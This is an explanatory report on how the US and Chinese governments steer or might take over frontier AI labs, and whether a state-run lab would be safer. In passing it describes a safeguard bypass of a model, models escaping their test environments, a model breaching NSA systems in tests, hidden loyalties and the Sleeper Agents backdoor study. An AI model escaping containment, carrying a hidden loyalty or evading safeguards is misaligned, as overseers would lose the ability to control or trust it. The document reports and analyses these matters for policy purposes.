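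Trump chose a voluntary scheme instead. Under his executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their hacking ability. A developer may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and may choose those partners with officials. A draft from May had allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models.

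OpenAI said within days that it would take part (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). The Congressional Research Service points out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the scheme could miss important models if a major developer declined, and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. By 3 August the administration had finished the detailed framework, but an official would not tell reporters what it contained (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

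The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but notes that it sets up a lot of permanent machinery. That machinery seems to have constrained labs in practice. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but does not name the models. A lab that sells to the government and wants to sell abroad has good reason to cooperate, whatever the order says about licences.

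In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) says the force told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". When Trump announced the force, he did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

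### The June directive on national security

Three days after the June order, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive to the military and the intelligence agencies that uses the government's power as a customer. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable or degrade an AI system they depend on, or change it substantially without the government's approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the policy. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year.

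The directive was plainly a response to the dispute with Anthropic. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai think it is meant to redefine the relationship between the US government and frontier AI companies. That fairly describes its effect on suppliers, but a lab that doesn't sell to national security agencies loses nothing by ignoring it.

The directive also allows agencies to "develop AI technologies internally" if security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable, though they should normally adapt commercial or open-source products. It calls for a plan within 90 days for high-security computing facilities, but provides no money for them.

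### Export controls and the restriction on Fable 5

The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual rules on public consultation and court review, so officials can act quickly and companies have few ways to challenge the outcome.

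On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US government ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because of this order, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It restored Fable 5 on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls on AI models.

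The letter did not explain the government's concern in detail. As Anthropic understood it, the reported way around Fable 5's safeguards was mainly to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to every company would stop almost all new releases. The company thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a clear and fair process.

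A later account suggests a more serious reason. In Chomsky's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models*, Senator Mark Warner says the head of the NSA reported that Mythos 5 got into almost all of the agency's cyber systems within hours during controlled tests. Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, so bypassing its safeguards might have given outsiders some of the same abilities. The government has not published its evidence, and it is still unclear which concern mattered more.

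The restriction came ten days after Trump's order ruled out mandatory approval of new models. It showed that the government could take a frontier model off the market without a new law. But export controls can only stop a lab from supplying people. They can't make the lab give the government a model or train a better one.

### Secrecy and the cryptography research

The government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. That includes its own test results and the work a lab does for it under a classified contract, but not the weights of a model that a company trained with its own money. The Atomic Energy Act makes an exception for nuclear weapons, keeping information about their design secret even if a private citizen works it out, but Congress has passed no such law for AI.

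The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the patent office bar an inventor from disclosing an invention if a defence agency thinks disclosure would harm national security. In 1978 the NSA used it against George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin who had applied for a patent on an encryption device. The government withdrew the order after protests. The law applies only to inventions in patent applications, so a lab can avoid it by keeping its methods as trade secrets.

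From the summer of 2026, the labs and the government held private talks, which became public only in December, about dangerous cryptography research. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. According to VandeHei, the administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work, and it is unclear whether all of them paused. The NSA disputes reports that it asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

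In a joint statement of 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The labs said they had told the government promptly and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They also said they were keeping their methods secret, had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks.

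The statement does not mention a pause, and it argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. But the government got much of what a secrecy order would have given it, apparently without issuing one. If the labs had insisted on publishing, the government would have had a harder case to make. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code as speech, and scientific papers have at least as strong a claim to that protection.

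### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act contains the strongest powers the president could use on a lab without taking it over. A priority order requires a company to fill a government contract before its other orders. In March 2020, for example, Trump told officials to use the act to make General Motors accept and prioritise contracts for ventilators. An allocation order lets the government decide who receives scarce materials, services or facilities. Before using the act to control a civilian market in this way, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to defence. Anyone who wilfully disobeys an order can be fined or imprisoned for up to a year.

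These powers are better suited to obtaining computing power than AI models. A government with its own lab could use them to get chips or data-centre time ahead of private customers. In February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use the act to get Claude without Anthropic's two restrictions, but that had a weaker legal basis. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that Claude without the restrictions was a different product, and that its usage policy was one of its regular terms.

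The government could reasonably answer the first argument by saying that Anthropic already supplied the models and that only the contract limited their use. It would have had much more trouble ordering Anthropic to retrain Claude. No court has decided either question, because Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk instead of using the act.

Most of the DPA's powers are temporary, including priority orders, allocation and section 705 surveys, but the provision on voluntary agreements is permanent. The extension in force when Hegseth made his threat ran to 30 September 2026, so an order issued today under the temporary powers is valid only if Congress has extended the act since. Neither the June order nor the national-security directive relies on the DPA.

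A successful order under the Defense Production Act (DPA) would get the government an existing model or the compute to run it. The government would still depend on the lab's researchers for the next model, and an unwilling lab could do only what the order required. The DPA is therefore a better substitute for renting a model than for having the capacity to train one.

### Seizure and the steel case

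In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued. Truman argued that his general powers as president and commander in chief allowed the seizure, but the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given Truman the authority he needed.

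Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorised the action, uncertain when Congress was silent, and weakest when the action went against Congress's wishes. The steel seizure belonged in the weakest group, because in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize companies during labour disputes.

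A president who seized an AI lab by order alone would face the same objection. The original DPA allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The Selective Service law still lets the president take over a plant that refuses certain compulsory orders for the armed forces. Congress wrote that provision for factories and physical goods, and no court has decided whether it covers a trained model.

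Congress could pass a law to take over a lab, but the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay fair compensation, normally the lab's market value. Anthropic was worth about $965 billion in mid-2026, more than the Pentagon's 2025 budget. That amount would fund the $40-billion-a-year state lab for 24 years. Taking only a copy of the weights would be cheaper, but the copy would soon be outdated.

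According to the Cairo Review, a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in relation to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had used the same words in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, which would have the Energy Department draw up options for oversight. Asking officials for options does not authorise a seizure, and would not satisfy the court's test in the steel case.

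### Soft nationalisation in the United States

Soft nationalisation is growing state control over a company that stays privately owned. The Cairo Review argued in June 2026 that it was already under way in the United States and would probably proceed in three stages:

- **Visibility.** Labs report on their models, large computing clusters and safety incidents, and let officials test what they build.
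- **Conditional permission.** Officials gain a say over risky releases and over who may use the models.
- **Operational integration.** Labs do classified development, set aside capacity for the government and get priority for chips and electricity.

The essay expects full nationalisation to become a serious option only if these stages fail to satisfy the government, or after a crisis.

In practice the stages have overlapped. The government took a second-stage measure, restricting Fable 5, almost two months before it finished the voluntary framework for testing models. Parts of the third stage were also in place by then, since several companies had agreed to put models on classified networks and Anthropic had engineers working inside the NSA. But the government is not publicly known to have reserved a lab's computing capacity or directed its training.

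The Cairo Review also names four triggers that could push Washington into the third stage or beyond. The table compares them with what happened in 2026.

| Trigger | Events in 2026 | Government response |
|---|---|---|
| A model with clearly dangerous abilities | Mythos 5 entered NSA systems in tests; labs found weaknesses in cryptography | Restricted access; close consultation over disclosure |
| Officials learn of a major advance too late or cannot test it | No known case, but some models escaped their test environments | A demand that labs report incidents |
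| The military comes to depend on frontier models | The Pentagon relied heavily on Claude, then had to replace it | More suppliers and stricter contract terms |
| A Chinese breakthrough or similar shock | Kimi K3 came close to the best American models | No known move to take over a lab |

The government responded to the AI models' escapes more by cooperating with the companies than by compelling them. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the government and the companies were planning secret safety measures, while lawmakers criticised the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc".

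At least two of the triggers had occurred by December, but the US government had not tried to take over a lab. This supports the Cairo Review essay's main prediction that the United States would prefer indirect control to ownership. It also makes the triggers a poor guide to when a takeover might happen, since the essay does not specify how severe an event would have to be.

The essay gives two other reasons to take soft nationalisation seriously. Cloud companies may become informal regulators, because Amazon's cloud business reportedly alerted officials to the problem with Fable 5. Each unexplained restriction also makes Chinese open-weight models more attractive abroad, since Washington cannot switch off a copy someone has already downloaded.

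### How Beijing steers private labs

China's government has more ways to direct private companies, and it uses them routinely. Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public has generally had to pass a security assessment and register the model with the internet regulator. A national technical standard lists 31 kinds of risk to test for, including political content the government forbids. The regulator had registered 346 services by March 2025. Registration lets officials influence a product before it launches, a power the American order of June 2026 expressly avoids creating.

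Beijing also controls much of the money and compute that labs need. State-owned companies and government offices are large customers, so officials can help a lab by buying its services. The Cairo Review reports that the agency overseeing the biggest state companies is pressing them to invest more in compute, and that the latest five-year plan calls for the state to buy and lease computing services and to manage capacity nationally. American export controls increase this leverage, because a lab that can't easily buy advanced chips abroad has more reason to please the officials who allocate them at home.

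Officials also have channels inside the companies. The Communist Party's rules call for a branch in any organisation with at least three Party members, and company law requires firms to accommodate one. In a large state-owned company, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In a private firm, the branch usually has no formal vote, but officials can use it to get information and make their wishes known. State bodies also take small stakes with special rights, as they did at ByteDance. In 2023 they bought 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary, though a different part of Alibaba makes its Qwen models.

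According to the Cairo Review, Beijing would consider stronger measures after a serious safety or political incident, during a crisis over Taiwan, or if a lab became indispensable and resisted guidance. Beijing might also act if the United States made a dangerous advance while China still relied on firms with different aims, or if labs moved their computing beyond the government's reach. Even then, it would probably begin with tighter licences, more Party involvement and guaranteed government access.

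The main argument against a takeover is that it would drive away the young researchers Chinese labs depend on, who expect high pay, quick decisions and freedom to try new designs. A state-owned lab that lost them could fall behind even with the best access to chips. Official policy on pay and on movement between companies and research institutes suggests that the Chinese government knows this. It has also seen researchers from the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence go on to found the companies behind GLM and Kimi.

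Beijing could stop researchers from leaving the country, but that would not make them work as well as before. It could also take ownership of a lab and leave its pay, managers and research plans alone, as Taiwan largely did with TSMC. It would lose fewer people that way, but it would gain little beyond what it can already get by steering a private lab.

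## Whether a state-run lab would be safer

The US and Chinese governments can already steer private labs without owning them, so supporters of a state-run lab need another reason to build one, and they most often cite safety. They fear that spies will steal a model's weights, that competing companies will neglect precautions, and that people will lose control of the most capable systems. Critics reply that a single government project could make some of these dangers worse and help a few people seize power.

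Much of the debate concerns AI more powerful than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can match people at every kind of mental work, while superintelligence would surpass them. No state is publicly known to have run a project to build either, so many of the arguments rely on comparisons with nuclear weapons or on imagined scenarios.

### The forecast of a government project

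The best-known forecast is in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of the June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, an AI investor who had worked at OpenAI. He predicted "some form of government AGI project" in the United States by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. The labs might work for the Defense Department as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with the government and the cloud companies, so the state would not necessarily own them.

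Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI as the first of its 32 recommendations. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China, and all 12 members approved the report. The commission wanted Congress to let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which puts an order ahead of all others under the Defense Production Act. So despite its name, the programme would mostly have paid companies to go faster. The recommendation did not mention safety or give any evidence that China had a similar programme.

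Congress has not set up such a programme. Aschenbrenner's forecast has up to two years left to run, and so far he has been right that the government would be alarmed, but not about how it would respond. He expected a frightening demonstration, such as an AI that could hack critical systems, and Mythos 5's reported success against the NSA's systems in tests came close to that. The government responded by testing models, restricting some of them and buying from several companies. The labs have not merged, and Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public. He also hoped for a coalition of democracies, but in June Washington cut its allies off from Fable 5.

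The Cairo Review expects indirect control, with labs working much like defence contractors. This would match the loosest version of Aschenbrenner's forecast, but it would not give the government the single merged project he thought safety required.

### Protecting the weights from theft

Aschenbrenner's main argument is about spies. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his prediction that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. Outsiders can't tell whether he was right, because a successful theft might stay secret. Chinese companies' progress doesn't settle the question either, since they do good research themselves and can train on the outputs of American models.

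He thinks no private company could withstand a full Chinese espionage campaign. A government project could vet its researchers thoroughly, monitor them, make them work in secure rooms and put guards around the data centres. The most careful published comparison, Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), accepts much of this. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes the paper as a rough research note. It agrees that one project would have fewer security systems to defend and could spend more on each. But a single project would also be a more tempting target, and spies might attack it before its defences were ready. With enough staff and buildings, it could even give spies more ways in than several smaller labs would.

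Suppose, for illustration, that three labs each have a 20% chance of losing their best model to spies in a given year, and that the risks are independent. The chance that at least one lab loses its model is then 49%, so a single project would be safer even if its own risk were 40%, twice that of any one lab. But if the government helped each lab cut its risk to 10%, the chance of at least one theft would fall to 27%, and a single project would be safer only if its own risk were below that.

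The US government has a mixed record of protecting secrets. Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA, and criminals and foreign states used some of them in attacks around the world. The NSA theft is better evidence than the nuclear comparison because it involved software, which thieves can copy as easily as model weights. It shows that a secret government site doesn't guarantee security, though it doesn't show that companies do better.

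Forethought thinks the government could in principle protect several labs, either by providing security itself or by requiring companies to pay for it. It also thinks a single project would do more to keep models from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have an even stronger motive if there were only one project. The risk of theft is therefore a good reason for the government to help with security, but a weaker reason to merge the labs.

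### Racing between companies and between states

Companies have an incentive to release models before their rivals do, even if they would prefer more time for testing. Merging the companies into one project would remove most of that incentive, although teams within the project could still compete. There is some evidence that competition weakens the limits a company sets on how its models are used. When Anthropic refused two military uses of Claude, its competitors took over the work.

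Competition can also encourage caution. Companies look for faults in each other's models, publish safety research to appear responsible, and try to win customers who want reliable products. Forethought thinks these benefits and regulation could make a world of several labs less dangerous than it first seems. It admits that such a new field is hard to regulate well, and that the case for one project would be stronger without good regulation.

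The effect on the lead over China is harder to judge. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together used about 4.5 million H100 equivalents, more than two and a half times what OpenAI used alone. A merged project with most of that compute might pull further ahead of China, which would give it more time to stop and test a dangerous model. But much of the compute serves customers, and a large government project might be slower and less inventive than the separate companies.

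China could also merge its own labs in response. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the United States is 24 months from AGI and China is 30 months away, so the American lead is six months. If merging makes the American project 25% faster, it finishes in 19.2 months and its lead grows to 10.8 months. If China then speeds up by the same percentage, it finishes in 24 months and the American lead shrinks to 4.8 months, less than before either country merged its labs.

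Nobody knows how Beijing would react to a state-run American lab, because Washington has not tried one. So far, steering companies has suited Beijing as a response to private American labs. The Cairo Review warns that when American labs present safety and a lead over China as the same goal, Chinese officials will see the labs' ties with the US government as an attempt at containment. An openly declared national project would confirm that suspicion. Its leaders might also find it politically difficult to use their lead for safety. If Congress had funded the project to beat China, its director would have trouble justifying a six-month pause.

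### Time for safety work and outside checks

Aschenbrenner thinks the most dangerous period will come when AI systems take over AI research and improve faster than regulators can follow. Somebody might then have to decide within days whether to delay a training run because of ambiguous test results. He wants a clear chain of command for such decisions and does not trust competing start-ups to make them, though he does not assume that officials are wise.

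A government could get some of this without a monopoly. Frazier and Rozenshtein proposed voluntary agreements under which labs could hold back a dangerous model together. This would be slower than an order from one director, but several companies would have to accept that the danger was real, which is useful in cases where a director acting alone would have been wrong.

In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic could question the government's reasons partly because a competitor's model could find the same software flaws. If there were only one project, run by the state, nobody outside it would have a comparable model, and few independent experts could judge what its managers told Congress. The government would also have to regulate its own lab.

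The history of nuclear energy suggests that letting a government agency oversee its own work is a serious problem. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until 1974, when Congress split it up, largely because the two jobs conflicted. The government's weapons sites mostly supervised themselves, and cleaning up sites such as Hanford will cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Officials at a secret AI lab would have similar reasons to put production first and hide mistakes, although nuclear waste is too different from AI for the comparison to show how dangerous a model would be.

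The first atomic test is a more favourable example from the same history. Before it, scientists checked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recount that the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and that the calculated risk was lower. This shows that state scientists can take an extreme danger seriously. But they could calculate that risk, whereas nobody has a reliable way to calculate the chance of losing control of a superintelligent system.

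### Whether a small group could seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the fullest account of this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A person who wants to seize a country has always needed help from soldiers, officials and many others, any of whom may refuse. If AI could do their jobs, a small group would need far fewer people. They describe three ways this could happen:

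- Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that openly obey them and nobody else.
- Somebody inside a lab could train a hidden loyalty into models that the army or government later uses.
- A small group could keep the best models to itself and use them to plan, hack or design weapons.

The head of a private company could try any of these too. Aschenbrenner uses this to argue for government control, since he would no more let a chief executive command superintelligence than nuclear weapons. In his view, courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, while AI labs' special governance arrangements failed their first test.

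The two sides disagree most clearly about whether a state-run lab would be safer. Leaders depend on their generals, who can therefore refuse illegal orders, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect AI to reduce that dependence. A government that already has an army, a police force and the only frontier model would then face fewer obstacles to seizing power than a company would. Nuclear weapons are a poor guide here because they can't replace the officials who run a government. Control of nuclear weapons isn't always shared, either. The US president alone can order a launch, though Gibbons notes that some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to approve one, and that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority.

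The idea that a model could have hidden loyalties has some experimental support. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers from Anthropic and other organisations trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this hidden behaviour. A model that could recognise its master and help overthrow a government would need far more ability and is still hypothetical.

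Forethought thinks several labs would reduce the risk because each would have experts who could detect a rival's hidden loyalties, and because competition would force them to sell good models to everyone else. A single project could copy some of these protections. For example, the law could let many companies adapt and sell its models, and ban the project from political lobbying or investing in the media. But a government could repeal such rules, and a very powerful project might ignore them.

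For this reason, Forethought tentatively concludes that one project would probably do more harm than good, though it considers the question very uncertain. The conclusion also depends on its estimate of a less than 10% chance that misaligned AI causes a catastrophe. Someone who put that chance at 50%, and believed one project could substantially reduce it, might reasonably accept a higher risk of a coup.

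### The argument that rivals would sabotage the project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang object to a Manhattan Project for AI because they think China would not let the United States finish it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they wrote the paper.

The argument begins with the possibility that a superintelligent AI could design weapons or defences for its owner that make a rival's nuclear arsenal useless. If its owner lost control of it, every country would be in danger. A rival government would therefore fear the project whether it succeeded or failed, and could not rely on promises of peaceful use.

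The rival could also act against the project. A frontier project needs enormous data centres, which are visible to satellites and depend on power, cooling and a steady supply of chips. Building them underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. The rival could start with quiet measures and move to more violent ones if those failed.

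| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading researchers' messages |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupting a training run, or making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling a data centre's cooling or power |
| Physical attack | Striking a data centre or its power station with missiles |
| Wider hostilities | Threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI |

Governments that expected rivals to sabotage their AI projects would not try for a monopoly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes relations between the great powers. They also think governments should make it more stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation, inspecting each other's projects and building data centres far from cities.

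Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that the comparison holds. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI improves gradually and gives a rival no obvious moment to act (Wildeford and Delaney, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*). The rival may misjudge how capable a model is, and a developer may move its training elsewhere after an attack. The threat also may not be believable, because they say US policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and China might prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear war.

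In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold's main objection to deterrence is that a rival's progress is hard to see. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better monitoring and security could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks ineffective, leaving only the threat of missiles, which would make deterrence dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM depends on stopping a project early rather than on retaliating afterwards, so the victim need not know who attacked. They propose one fairly clear limit, the use of a large fleet of AI systems to design the next generation without people. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks this stage could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for a rival to respond, but Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections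 put it at months or years. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND point out that a country that gives up a programme is about as badly off as one that loses it to sabotage, so the threat may not deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still make a determined country spend money on defences and choose less risky methods.

The best real evidence on sabotage between states comes from Iran, where the Stuxnet computer worm damaged uranium centrifuges around 2010. The attack showed that one state can secretly sabotage another's advanced technology, but it delayed Iran's programme without ending it. Unlike the United States and China, Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to threaten its attackers. Predictions about whether either of those two countries would attack the other's data centres rest on scenarios.

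If the argument is right, it applies to private labs as well as state-run ones. Anthropic's business plan depends on AI that improves AI, which is close to the limit that Hendrycks and Khoja propose, and China would have reason to sabotage a private lab that crossed that limit. A state-run lab would add to the danger mainly by putting more hardware in fewer places and making the government's intentions harder to deny.

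### Shared laboratories and more limited ones

Several proposals try to keep the benefits of central control while limiting who can misuse it. The most ambitious is an international laboratory modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. About two dozen countries pay for CERN according to their means and govern it through a council. An AI version would let members share the cost and watch one another, so no single government could secretly use the best model against the rest.

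CERN is a weak precedent for a frontier AI lab. Its founding agreement rules out military work and requires it to publish its results, but a lab that published the weights of a dangerous model would defeat its own purpose. CERN also spends little more than a billion Swiss francs a year, while a lab that matched Anthropic would cost about $40 billion. A closer precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, a US proposal for international control of dangerous atomic work, which the Soviet Union rejected. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that policymakers have shown less interest in a CERN for AI than in a national project. A coalition that left out the United States would have to withstand American pressure.

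The idea still has supporters. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a draft treaty and tentatively finds such a project feasible and desirable, but Forethought calls the series work in progress and does not plan to continue it. According to The Cairo Review, Chris Lehane of OpenAI has suggested a looser arrangement, in which the United States would use its lead to build a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, possibly with China as a member. Such a body would inspect others' projects but not train models itself.

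Forethought also describes a narrower national project that would do only pre-training and safety testing. It would have to share models close to its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would keep the largest training runs in one place without giving the project control of every product. But much of the improvement in models now comes from post-training, so companies could make a model more dangerous after the project had tested it. Each company that held the weights would also be another target for spies.

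| Design | Who trains the models | Closest working example |
|---|---|---|
| Single national project | One state-run or merged lab | Manhattan Project, for weapons |
| Central pre-training project | The state makes base models; companies adapt them | None |
| International laboratory | A body that several states own | CERN, for physics |
| Public testing laboratory | Private companies | Britain's AI Security Institute |

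A public testing laboratory is the most modest design and the only one with a working example in AI. Britain's institute has tested companies' models since 2023, and the Federation of American Scientists has proposed a US laboratory that would do similar work. Such a laboratory would not stop a race, but it would give the government staff who can recognise a dangerous model, which it would need before it could run a frontier lab safely. The government would also have no model of its own to misuse.
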